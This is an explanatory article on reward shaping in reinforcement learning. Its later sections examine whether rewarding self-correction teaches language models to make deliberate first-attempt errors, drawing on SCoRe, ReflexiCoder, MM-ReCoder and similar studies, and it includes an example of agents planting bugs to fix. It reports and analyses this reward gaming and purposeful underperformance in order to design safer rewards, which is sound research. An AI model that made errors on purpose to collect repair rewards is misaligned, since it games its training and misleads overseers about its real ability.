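The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose two routes lead from one state to another, and the added rewards total 5 points on the first and 3 on the second. If the second route is better by 1 point under the original reward, the addition makes the first better by 1 point. To rule out such reversals in every task, the designer must make the added total the same on all routes between the same two states. The designer can then pick any starting state and use the total added reward collected on the way to each other state as that state's potential, which gives the formula above.

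A cycle ends where it began, so the rewards along it should sum to zero. A positive total rewards the system for going round, while a negative total can deter it from a loop it needs to make, such as going back to fetch a key.

In a particular task, though, other additions to the reward may be harmless. If the bicycle could only move forward, giving 3 points per step would do no damage, even without deducting points for moving back. The chapter *Reward Shaping* calls the converse partial because it assumes that the task allows a complete set of moves between states, and mentions a later version with weaker assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by identifying every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

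### Discounting and the end of the episode

According to Parr, practitioners sometimes leave the factor γ out of the formula. In the bicycle example with a discount factor of 0.9, the correct formula adds 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 points for every step that the bicycle stands still at the fourth position. If it never finishes, these penalties eventually cancel everything it earned by getting there. Without γ in the formula, standing still adds nothing, and the bicycle keeps the 8.1 discounted points it collected on the way. Going back and forth also earns points again, since 3 points gained now are worth more than 3 points lost a step later.

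The guarantee can also fail when episodes end in different states. The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) then depends on the final state, which the system can choose. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one final state earns 100 points and has a potential of 10, while another earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second is worth 1,000γ, so the system prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Time limits cause the same problem because they can stop an episode in any state.

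Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the system has built up. In the undiscounted bicycle example, the move to the goal would earn 100 − 9 = 91 points, and the direct ride would earn 97 in total, the same as with no added reward. Skipping the added reward on the last step isn't enough, because the states just before the end may have different potentials.

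After this correction, the added rewards can help only if the training method gives different steps different credit. They sum to −Φ(s₀) for every attempt at the same task, so they have no effect when the method compares those attempts and gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

### When the measure of progress is wrong

A potential can be a poor measure of progress without changing the best policy, because the system eventually loses whatever reward it gains from the error. But as Parr points out, a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration on the wrong states. This matters because developers usually stop training before a system has found the best policy.

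The ideal potential is the highest return the system can still earn from each state. If designers knew this, they would hardly need to train the system, so they use estimates. Klassen describes a test by Ng and colleagues in a grid where each step lost the system 1 point and moves went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Ng's team estimated the remaining return as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a position eight squares away had a potential of −10.

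Potential-based shaping can't fix a bad original reward. The racing boat earned its points from the game's score, so adding a potential would leave circling in the lagoon as rewarding as before. The designers would have to replace the score with a reward more closely tied to winning the race.

Sometimes the reward for progress is the whole reward, as with improvement bonuses for language models. The designer then wants the final state to affect the total, and setting its potential to zero would remove the incentive to do any work. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 1 point for each gram of dirt removed from the floor and loses 1 point for each gram added. Without discounting, its total is the dirt on the floor at the start minus the dirt at the end, so it gains nothing by bringing in dirt and cleaning it up. It can still gain by dirtying the floor before the owner first measures it.

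This charge is harder to apply to software bugs, because the payer may not see a bug when the agent plants it. The payer could instead deduct 10 points whenever a new bug comes to light and add 10 when the agent fixes it. An agent that plants a bug, reports it and fixes it would then earn nothing. But an agent that finds and fixes a years-old bug would earn nothing either, and it would lose points by reporting a bug it couldn't fix. The payer can avoid these problems only by finding out which bugs the agent caused.

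### Rewards that depend on the past

The original theorem assumes that each state has a fixed potential. Many training bonuses don't fit this assumption because they depend on what the system has already seen. A novelty bonus, for example, shrinks as a place becomes familiar. Forbes and colleagues recount an experiment that rewarded a system for going where it was less able to predict what would happen. The system became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images, which it could never learn to predict.

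Potentials that change over time are still safe if each move uses the old state's potential at the old time and the new state's potential at the new time. Converting an arbitrary bonus into a potential has been harder. Forbes and colleagues explain that a 2015 method that seemed to do this protects only the first action in a run, and that later actions can be worse than before. A replacement gradually reduces the weight of the bonus to zero during training, which protects the final policy but also removes the bonus's guidance.

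Forbes and colleagues instead allow the potential to depend on the whole history of training. The sum still telescopes, and the best policies remain the best as long as the amount left over at the end of an episode doesn't give the system a reason to change its actions. Their two related methods for converting existing bonuses into this form both require that a bonus not depend on what the system does later, which excludes most bonuses for keeping future options open.

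The experiments tested the methods in two small simulated worlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff. The converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up training. The proofs apply more generally, but the experiments don't show how much the methods would help in a large system.

### One-time milestones and capped bonuses

Designers often use simpler rules, such as rewarding a milestone only once or capping the total that the system can collect from one kind of bonus in an episode. Both rules stop endless cycles, but the system may still earn more reward by going out of its way to collect the bonus.

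Suppose Klassen's bicycle starts at the third position, next to the fourth. It can ride straight to the goal or first go back to the first position, which adds four steps. Under the milestone rule, it earns 3 points the first time it visits each position other than its starting point. Under the cap, it earns 3 points for every step forward, up to a total of 9.

| Added reward | Straight to the goal | Back to the first position, then to the goal |
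|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 95 |
| One-time milestones | 102 | 104 |
| Capped bonus | 102 | 104 |
| Difference in potential | 102 | 98 |

Both simple rules make the detour the better choice. Once the bicycle has collected all 9 points, further detours only add steps, so the loss is limited. The designer could prevent the detour in this example by lowering the bonus below the 2 points that the bicycle loses by stepping back and forth once. In a more complicated task, the designer may not know how many points a detour loses.

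A milestone does less harm if every route to the goal passes through it, such as a door the system has to open. Without discounting, every successful run then gets the same bonus, so the bonus does not favour one successful route over another. But a run that opens the door and then fails also keeps the bonus, which can make a policy that often opens the door but rarely reaches the goal look better than it is.

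If the state records which one-time milestones the system has passed, the number passed can serve as a potential that rises with each new milestone. The bonus changes the best policy because the system keeps this potential at the end of the episode. Grześ recommends setting the potential to zero at the end, which would remove the reason for the detour.

### Taking the bonuses back after success

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) combines one-time bonuses with a deduction at the end of an episode, made only if the agent succeeds. Its agents move around a simulated grid, following instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key". The task itself gives a reward only when an agent completes the whole instruction, which rarely happens early in training.

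ELLA therefore also rewards simpler subtasks, such as going to the red ball. A program trained on examples detects when the agent has completed a subtask. Another program uses the subtasks completed in successful episodes to learn which ones are relevant. The agent earns a bonus λ the first time it completes a relevant subtask in an episode, and repeating it earns nothing.

If the agent completes the whole instruction at step N, ELLA subtracts

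γᵗ⁻ᴺλ

from the final reward for each bonus that it gave at an earlier step t. Discounting makes the deduction larger than the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the agent earns bonuses of 1 point at steps 2 and 5 and succeeds at step 8. ELLA deducts 1.88 points for the first bonus and 1.37 for the second. After discounting, these deductions exactly cancel the bonuses, so the successful episode has the same return as it would have had without them. The agent gains nothing by completing an extra subtask on the way to success.

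Mirchandani and colleagues let the agent keep its bonuses when it fails. If they cancelled these too, every failed episode would have a return of zero, and the agent might learn little from them. But an agent that could earn enough from subtasks would then have a reason to fail on purpose. They prevent this by keeping the bonus small:

λ < γᴴr_H / n

H is the maximum number of steps in an episode, r_H is the reward for succeeding at step H, and n is the number of available subtasks. An agent that collects every bonus but fails earns less than one that succeeds at the last step.

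This limit can be very strict. In one task, there were 36 subtasks and an episode could last 128 steps. Success earned almost 20 points at the start but only 2 at the end. Even without discounting, the bonus would have to stay below 2/36, or about 0.06 points. Mirchandani and colleagues note that a designer who knows roughly how long the task takes, or how many subtasks an episode really contains, can safely use a larger bonus.

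The limit also assumes that the best policy always succeeds. Suppose success earns 10 points, and an agent can collect 1 point in bonuses before failing. A policy that succeeds half the time and collects no bonuses when it fails averages 5 points. One that succeeds only 46% of the time but collects the bonuses in every failure averages 4.6 + 0.54 = 5.14 points. The worse policy therefore earns more, even though every failed run earns less than a successful one.

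In the experiments, agents usually learned in fewer attempts with ELLA than with the original reward alone or with an earlier method of rewarding progress. ELLA didn't help on a set of tasks that consisted mostly of going to the right object. It helped only marginally on the hardest set, which had more than 1.5 million possible instructions, because the agent rarely saw the same one twice and ELLA had difficulty learning which subtasks were relevant. Mirchandani and colleagues ran each method only three times per task.

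## Does rewarding self-correction teach a language model to make mistakes first?

ELLA takes back its bonuses when the agent succeeds, so the agent gains nothing by taking a detour. Rewards for self-correction usually let the model keep the bonus. To teach language models to notice and repair their own errors, some developers reward the improvement from a first answer to a second. A model can increase this reward by getting the first answer wrong, just as the bug-fixing agent can plant a bug to repair later.

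In one published experiment, a model's first answers got much worse when it was given a bonus for improving on them. An earlier method used a bonus ten times as large, relative to the reward for a good answer, and the model's first answers got better. The outcome seems to depend on how much the first answer earns by itself and on whether the bonus can reinforce the first answer during training.

### Models that did not correct themselves

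Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) presented the earlier method, SCoRe, developed at Google DeepMind, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They studied self-correction without outside help. The model answers a problem, receives a message that there might be an error in its solution, and answers again. The message is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

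Without special training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark on the first attempt but only 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. After training on cases in which it had corrected its own wrong answer, the model still solved only 41.2% of the problems on the second attempt. After training on a set that paired wrong answers with right ones from separate attempts, its accuracy rose slightly, from 52.4% on the first attempt to 54.2% on the second. The researchers then added examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave good answers alone. With the paired set, the model learned this too well, solving 55.0% of the problems on both attempts without correcting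 a wrong answer or spoiling a right one.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the training examples contained errors the model had made before training. The model got better at correcting those errors but worse at correcting the different ones it made after training. Second, the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it with few or no changes, which they call behaviour collapse.

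Reinforcement learning removes the first problem, because the model trains on its own errors, but not the second. When the researchers rewarded only the second answer, accuracy rose on both attempts but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the answer right at once and repeating it. Only learning to correct answers helps with a new problem that the model initially gets wrong.

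SCoRe therefore trains the model in two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The model can then earn more only by learning to correct itself. The second stage rewards both answers and adds an improvement bonus to the second attempt:

α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. A model gains α for correcting a wrong answer and loses α for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

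### What two attempts earn

Adding the bonus to the rewards for the two answers gives

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

Two right answers earn 2 points, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. If α is above 1, a model that can correct its error earns more by answering wrongly first. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which made the totals 2 and 11. With those totals, even a model that could always give two right answers would earn more on average by answering wrongly first if it could correct more than 2 in 11 of its errors, or about 18%.

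The bonus looks like potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the step that produces the first answer. If the model also earned α for getting the first answer right, two right answers would earn 2 + α, one point more than a wrong answer followed by a right one.

A total of 11 points can teach the model to get its first answer wrong only if later rewards count toward that answer's return. SCoRe's training used a discount factor of zero, so each answer's return was only its own immediate reward. The first answer earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, whatever happened next.

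With the bonus, a right second answer earned 11 points more than a wrong one, rather than 1 point more, whether or not the first answer was right. After a right first answer, a right second answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 10. After a wrong first answer, a right second answer earned 11 points and a wrong one earned nothing. The model therefore had as much reason to keep a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

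### Why SCoRe's first answers improved

The table shows accuracy on the 500 problems after different kinds of training.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| SCoRe without the improvement bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% |

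First-attempt accuracy was the same with and without the bonus, so the bonus can't explain the rise from 52.6% to 60.0%. The direct reward for a correct first answer is a better explanation, since training on single answers raised first-attempt accuracy slightly more. The bonus added 1.8 points to second-attempt accuracy, but that is only nine problems, so a repeat of the experiment might give a different gain.

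Kumar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.0 Pro to write code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, its first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% before training to 52.4% afterwards, a difference of two problems. Second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. The first-attempt drop is too small to suggest that the model learned to make mistakes first.

In another experiment, they did pass later rewards back to the first answer, with a discount factor of 0.8 and α set to 1. The model stopped correcting itself, as it had under ordinary reinforcement learning. This might suggest that crediting the first answer with the bonus is safe, but the numbers didn't give the model a reason to fail. The return for its first answer was

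r₁ + 0.8(r₂ + r₂ − r₁) = 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂

so two right answers earned 1.8 points and a wrong answer followed by a right one earned 1.6. With α at 10 and the same discount factor, the returns would have been 1.8 and 8.8. In general, failing first pays when α times the discount factor is greater than 1. SCoRe's results therefore say little about what a large bonus would do if it reached the first answer.

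### First answers that collapsed

*Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which rewarding self-correction did affect the first answer. A model with 4 billion parameters was trained to locate parts of objects in images, such as the handle of a mug. The model finds the whole object and draws a box around the part. It then generates a critique of the box, indicates whether it will adjust the box, and gives a final answer.

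The model writes all of this in a single response. The training compares four responses to the same query and strengthens everything in the better ones, including their first answers. The main score is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. It is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for one that misses completely.

The reward includes this score for both answers and a bonus for improving it from the first answer to the second. Normally, the model earns the bonus only if it also beats a baseline score from SAM 3, a separate model that finds things in images from short descriptions. The researchers ran SAM 3 on all the training queries in advance.

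To test whether the baseline was necessary, Mehrab and colleagues trained a version without it. Its first answers improved for a while, but then their overlap with the correct box collapsed towards zero. The researchers conclude that this model had learned to give poor first answers in order to increase the improvement from correction. With the baseline, first answers remained stable throughout training.

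The formulas in their appendix don't quite support this explanation. Let i be the overlap of the first answer and f that of the final one. Each counts double, and so does the difference between them, so the overlap rewards add up to

2i + 2f + (2f − 2i) = 4f

The same formula applies when the final answer is worse than the first, because the model loses the difference as a penalty. The first answer's score cancels out, as it does in SCoRe's sum when α is 1. A poor first answer followed by a good one earns the same as two good answers, so the reward gives the model no incentive to get the first answer either right or wrong.

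The first answers may have drifted because nothing in the overlap rewards kept them from changing. For example, a poor first box might lead the model to write a fuller criticism and then a better final answer. But the training also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, which should have slowed any drift.

Alternatively, the test may have removed the reward for the first answer as well as the baseline. The appendix introduces the test as a check on both, although it describes removing only the baseline. The labels on the training curves list final overlap as a reward and first overlap only as a measurement. If the first answer earned nothing by itself, the total for an improved answer was 4f − 2i, so a poor first answer did earn more. This would explain the collapse better, but the labels are weak evidence.

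Under either reading, first answers became almost useless when the improvement bonus had no outside baseline. This evidence comes from one altered reward on one task. SCoRe used a different model, task and training method, so although both results fit the calculation, they aren't a controlled comparison of bonuses that do and don't reach the first answer.

Mehrab and colleagues also penalise the model if it announces an adjustment and changes nothing, or changes its answer after saying that it won't. This penalty doesn't prevent the model from making errors to correct, because it can start with a poor box and truthfully announce an adjustment.

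### What an outside baseline protects

With an outside baseline B, the bonus counts only the part of the final score that is above both the first answer and the baseline:

max(0, 2f − 2 × max(i, B))

Suppose the model can reach a final overlap of 0.8. The table shows its total overlap reward for different first answers.

| Overlap of first answer | No baseline | Baseline of 0.6 | Baseline of 0.9 |
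|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

A higher baseline protects the first answer better but gives less reward for correction. With a baseline of 0.6, the model loses points if its first answer scores below 0.6, but the quality of the first answer still makes no difference between 0.6 and 0.8. A baseline of 0.9 protects the first answer completely, but the model can't beat it, so it never earns the improvement bonus.

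SAM 3 sometimes finds nothing in an image. The baseline for that query is then zero, so the column with no baseline applies. The model might still give good first answers to such queries because it learned to do so on others, but the reward doesn't require it.

Two other terms in the reward never had an outside baseline. One measures how close the corners of the box are to the correct ones, and the other measures how close a marked point is to a reference point inside the part. Both include a bonus for improving on the first answer. The overlap baseline indirectly protects the corner term, since a box with high overlap usually has its corners in nearly the right place. It does less to protect the point term, because the model could place the point badly at first and then correct it without losing any reward.

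Mehrab and colleagues suggest replacing SAM 3's score with a fixed number but haven't tested this. A constant of 0.5 would protect first answers up to that level on every query, including those where SAM 3 finds nothing. It would also make a bonus possible on queries where SAM 3 scores too high for the model to beat.

### A coding reward that favours failure

*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a program, reflect on it and revise it, all in one response. During training, automatic tests scored every version. As in the image experiment, the training gave one reward to the whole response, so any reward for improving the program also reinforced the first version.

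Their reward combines several parts. The table applies the formula and its published settings to a response with one reflection.

| Part of the reward | Wrong, then right | Right, then right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 1 | 1 |
| Final program passes all tests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in quality | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Efficiency: success after one reflection | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency: gain over the first program | 1 | 0 |
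| Total | 3.75 | 2.51 |

The model earns about 1.24 points more if its first program fails. If the score is the share of tests passed, even a small fault in the first program increases the reward. For example, a first program that passes 90% of the tests, followed by a perfect one, earns 2.79 points.

Jiang and colleagues' formula gives a higher reward to a failing program followed by a correct one than to two correct programs, although they argue that the highest reward naturally goes to a correct first program followed by one brief improvement. Failing first is risky because two failing programs earn only 0.75 points. But a model that could otherwise give two correct programs still earns more on average by failing first if it can repair more than about 59% of its errors.

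In this experiment, rewarding gains in quality seems to have made the model better at writing programs when it gave a single answer. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 52.2% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 37.8% for the original model. When the researchers removed the reward for changes in quality but kept the other parts, the model solved only 39.2%.

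But the single-answer test left out the instructions to reflect and revise, which the model had received throughout training. If the model had learned to make mistakes first only when given those instructions, this test would have missed it. With the instructions, the model reflected exactly once on each of the 164 HumanEval problems, and its final programs solved 95.7% of them, compared with 94.5% for single answers. These figures don't measure how many of the programs it wrote before reflecting were wrong.

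Individual examples don't help much either. In one example the researchers describe, the model's first program allowed equal values where the problem required each value to be larger than the last. The model then corrected this by changing one comparison sign. A reader can't tell whether the error was an ordinary slip or an induced one.

### Anchoring the reward on the first attempt

A developer can also make the first attempt count for most of the reward. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, did this when training models to write kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on graphics processors. The model has up to three attempts, receives error messages after each failure, and stops when a kernel passes. Leaving aside a bonus for early success, the reward is

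0.75s₁ + 0.25 × (highest score from any attempt)

where s₁ is the score of the first attempt. A kernel that doesn't compile or gives only wrong results scores −1, and a correct one scores 1 plus a bonus for speed.

A model whose first kernel is correct but gets no speed bonus scores 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 point. If its first kernel fails and its second is correct, it scores −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, which is 1.5 points less. The bonus for early success increases this difference because it is larger on the first attempt than on the second.

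The later attempts still affect what the model learns. If all the attempts fail, the reward is −1, compared with −0.5 when the model repairs its first kernel. Even when every first attempt in a group fails, training can therefore strengthen some of them because their errors were easier to fix.

Since the model stops at the first correct kernel, it could in principle fail on purpose to get another chance to write a faster one. But the faster kernel would need a speed bonus more than 6 points higher to make up for the failure, because only a quarter of the later kernel's score counts. The developer can rule this out by capping the speed bonus below that level.

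When Cheng and colleagues removed this reward design, the average success rate of single attempts fell from 88.6% to 83.5%. They argue that a reward with too much weight on the last or best attempt encourages the model to rely on later feedback. The drop is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that the model failed on purpose. Training without the design might have done less to improve first attempts.

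### Paying less for each further attempt

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that shrinks with every attempt. The model answers a mathematics problem and, if the answer is wrong, is told only to try again. A correct answer on attempt t ends the episode and earns γᵗ points, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.8 points on the first attempt, 0.64 on the second and 0.51 on the third.

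The model can collect this reward only once per problem, so delaying a correct answer always lowers its reward. Without the decay, it would earn 1 point whenever it succeeded. Failing first would then neither raise nor lower its reward, and it could reach the right answer by repeated guessing.

Liu and colleagues add a penalty for repeating answers because they had found the opposite problem in models trained on single attempts. When such a model failed five times in a row, it gave exactly the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases. The penalty is

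λ(1 − E/T)

where λ sets its size, E is the number of different answers and T is the number of attempts. Five identical answers lose 0.8λ, while five different ones lose nothing. A model that has run out of ideas can avoid the penalty by giving any new wrong answer, but it can't gain by inserting one before a right answer.

Training on several attempts with this simple feedback raised the multi-attempt success rate by up to 14% without making single answers worse. This result is for the feedback as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the decay.

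In tasks where nobody tells the model that it is wrong, a reward that decays steeply could discourage the model from checking its work when checking would help, just as a falling reward can lead an agent to submit a bug fix without testing it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model tries again only after a wrong answer, so it never has to choose between stopping and checking.

### Too little correction or too many errors

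The table compares the formulas on two attempts. MusaCoder's reward and the decaying reward stop after a right answer, so their figures in the first column are for one right answer. The figures leave out MusaCoder's bonuses for speed and early success, and assume that the decaying reward's repetition penalty doesn't apply.

| Reward | Right, then right | Wrong, then right | Wrong, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
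| SCoRe's sum, α = 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| SCoRe's sum, α = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| SCoRe's sum, α = 10 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| ReflexiCoder | 2.51 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| MusaCoder | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Decay of 0.8 per attempt | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |

In SCoRe's sum, a larger bonus gives the model more reason to repair an error. The repair is worth 1.5 points when α is 0.5 and 11 points when α is 10. But if the first answer receives credit for the total, a larger bonus can also reward the model for failing first. Failing and then repairing the error earns 0.5 points less than answering correctly both times when α is 0.5, but 9 points more when α is 10.

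In theory, a developer can avoid this trade-off by giving the first answer more weight. If a right first answer earned 12 points and α stayed at 10, two right answers would earn 13 points and a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11. The model would still gain 11 points by correcting a wrong answer, but it would earn 2 fewer points than if it had answered correctly both times.

The extra weight could bring back the first problem during training, because the model would mainly improve its first answers and have fewer errors left to practise correcting. On problems it had seen many times, it might have almost none. SCoRe's first stage avoids this by keeping the first answers close to the original model's, which leaves plenty of genuine errors to correct. Without that stage, second-attempt accuracy was 3 points lower.

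A model can stop correcting itself and still keep most of the benefit of self-correction training. In Mehrab and colleagues' full training, the model often revised its boxes at first and usually improved them. Later, its first answers became about as good as its final ones, and it consistently left them unchanged. The trained model scored 75.56 on a test of object parts, and 75.40 when asked for just one answer. A model trained without the self-correction steps scored 73.98, so the trained model kept nearly all the benefit even with a single answer.

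Correction remained useful after training with SCoRe. Kumar and colleagues gave the model a budget of 32 solutions per problem and chose the most common answer. Accuracy rose by 10.5 points when the model wrote 16 solutions and corrected each one once, compared with 7.4 points when it wrote 32 independent solutions.

Measuring self-correction by the gain between attempts has the same flaw as rewarding that gain. Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points, because the change in accuracy between attempts went from −11.2 to +4.4. A model could also improve that figure by doing worse on the first attempt. Final accuracy doesn't have this flaw, but it can't be used to detect induced errors that the model always corrects. To find those, a researcher could ask the same model for one answer to some problems and two answers to others. If its first answers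 are much worse when it is asked for two, it may have learned to withhold the right answer until the second attempt.

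## Will a system learn or choose these exploits at all?

An exploit that gives up points now to earn more later may raise the total reward, but training strengthens it only if the later reward counts towards the earlier act. In the self-correction experiments, for example, it mattered whether training credited the bonus for a repair to the first answer.

Suppose an error costs c points now and earns b extra points k turns later. If the training discounts rewards by a factor of γ per turn, the error pays when

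γᵏb > c

For example, an error might lose 1 point and its repair earn 5. With γ at 0.4, the 5 points are worth 2 if the repair comes on the next turn and 0.8 if it comes a turn later, so the error brings a net gain only if it is repaired on the next turn. With γ at 0.8, it brings a net gain if repaired within seven turns. With γ at zero, it never does. Some methods, including the one used to train ReflexiCoder, give a whole response one reward. The first attempt then gets full credit for the repair, as if γ were 1.

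The condition also covers delays. If an agent holds a bug fix until next week, c is the reward it would earn now and b is the reward it would earn next week. Splitting is different because two patches can earn separate rewards as soon as the agent submits them. A developer can keep training from reinforcing delays and planted errors by limiting how far back rewards count toward earlier actions, but preventing splitting requires changing the reward itself.

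### How far back should rewards count?

A short limit also stops training from reinforcing useful early work. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Kevin*, when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels for graphics processors over several turns. After each turn, the model received feedback on whether its kernel worked and how fast it ran. A failed kernel scored zero. A correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to the standard PyTorch version, so one that matched PyTorch's speed scored 1.3.

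At first, the researchers credited each turn with its own score only. This gave no reward for a slow or broken kernel that led to a fast one later. They also tried crediting every turn with the best score in the whole attempt, but this ignored what each turn had contributed. They then compared two ways of combining a turn's score with the later ones:

- The sum adds up the scores from that turn onwards, after discounting.
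- The maximum takes the largest of those discounted scores.

Neither formula includes a bonus for improvement, so a failed first kernel can increase the reward only if it leads to better kernels later. The final training run used four turns and the sum with γ at 0.4. Giving up a first score of 1.3 would then increase the reward only if it raised each of the three later scores by more than 2.1. With γ at 0.8, a rise of 0.67 in each would be enough.

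Under the maximum, a failed first kernel may not lower the first turn's return. If γ is 0.8 and the second kernel scores 2, that return is at least 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so it is the same whether the first kernel scores 1.3 or fails.

Of the four combinations Baronio and colleagues tested, the sum with γ at 0.4 had weaker results on the first turn but improved the most over eight turns. A model that made errors on purpose to correct them later would show the same pattern, but the pattern should then have been stronger with γ at 0.8, when later scores count for more.

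The researchers also compared the final model, Kevin, with one they had trained on single turns. Each model wrote 128 kernels for each of 100 tasks, either as 128 separate first attempts or as 16 attempts of eight turns each.

| Model | Tasks solved, one turn | Speed, one turn | Tasks solved, eight turns | Speed, eight turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 76% | 0.65 | 82% | 1.10 |
| Single-turn training | 73% | 0.70 | 82% | 0.85 |

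The speeds are averages for the fastest correct kernel, where 1 is the speed of the PyTorch version. Kevin's first attempts were slightly slower but solved three more tasks, which gives no sign that it had learned to fail first. But these figures can't rule it out, because a model that usually failed could still write one correct kernel in 128 attempts. The main experiments did not test for deliberate errors.

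### Training only the correction

A developer can also reward a repair without rewarding the error it fixes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics problems in *ScRPO*. Their models first trained on single answers in the usual way, while the researchers saved wrong answers in a pool, but only for problems that the model solved in roughly one-third to two-thirds of its attempts.

Every five training iterations, the model received problems from the pool along with its own wrong solutions. It analyzed each error and then wrote a new solution. A correct new solution earned 1 point, but the training reinforced only the analysis. The original error was already in the prompt, so the reward for correcting it could not reinforce the error itself.

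The smaller of the two models averaged 64.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.8% before training and 62.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The larger model averaged 77.8%, compared with 74.6% and 76.4%. The method gives up direct training of the corrected solutions during the correction stage. It also can't teach the model to write a first answer that is easier to check or repair, since nothing in the correction stage counts towards the first answer.

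Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart from an image. The model sees the chart that its first program draws, or an error message, and then revises the program. The researchers tried several rewards, all variations on

R₂ + wR₁ + bonus

Leaving aside small differences in format, R₁ and R₂ measure how closely the first and second charts match the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight w determines how much the first chart counts. The bonus is either absent or 0.1 points, which the model earns whenever R₂ exceeds R₁.

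Two of their training runs differ only in the bonus, so they are a cleaner test for induced errors than the object-parts experiment. The scores below are out of 100, and the last column shows how often the model repeated its first program.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 46.9% |
| Final score and bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 0.3% |
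| Final score, half the first score, and bonus | 85.0 | 85.5 | 55.6% |
| Shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempt, then final score only | 83.7 | 86.0 | 21.6% |

With the bonus and no weight on the first attempt, the model's first score fell by 15 points while its second barely changed. Only 64.5% of its first programs ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model deliberately made its first attempts very poor. The scores alone can't establish intent, but the result fits the condition exactly. The first attempt earned no reward of its own, so c was zero and even a small bonus meant that a poor start could raise the total reward.

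Giving the first attempt half weight stopped the collapse, although a slightly worse first attempt could still earn more in total. A first score of 0.84 followed by 0.85 earns 0.85 + 0.42 + 0.1 = 1.37 points, while two scores of 0.85 earn about 1.28. Lowering the first score raises the total as long as the drop is less than 0.2. The model did not learn this exploit, and more than half the time it repeated its program unchanged. Before the reinforcement learning, revising a working program had lowered its score on average, so the model may have produced too few small improvements for training to reinforce them.

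For the "shared first attempt" in the table, the model writes one program and then eight different revisions of it. The training compares the revisions with one another and reinforces only the better ones. A poor first program gives all eight revisions the same advantage, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The training also doesn't reinforce the first program itself.

This method produced genuine corrections but a lower final score than training on both attempts together. Tang and colleagues therefore added a second stage that credits both attempts with the final score, and this raised the final score to 86.0. The second stage rewards the first attempt again, but it omits the bonus, so a poor start followed by a good revision earns no more than two good attempts.

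### Giving each attempt its own credit

The two attempts can also train together under different rewards. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, trained a model to reproduce images in TikZ, a language for drawing figures. If the first program scores S₀ and the revision scores S₁, the credits are

first attempt: S₁

revision: S₁ − S₀

Suppose one attempt starts with a score of 0.8 and ends at 0.9, while another starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.9. The revisions earn 0.1 and 0.7, but both first programs earn 0.9, and the poor one gets no credit for the 0.7 gained by repairing it.

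This formula, like SCoRe's sum with α at 1, removes the gain from starting badly but adds no reason to start well. A poor first program is still risky in practice, because the revision may not fix it.

The first programs improved, drawing a valid image in 92.70% of 945 test cases, compared with 88.25% for a model that continued training on single attempts for the same number of iterations. Each two-part attempt also gives the model a second program to learn from, which may account for some of the difference.

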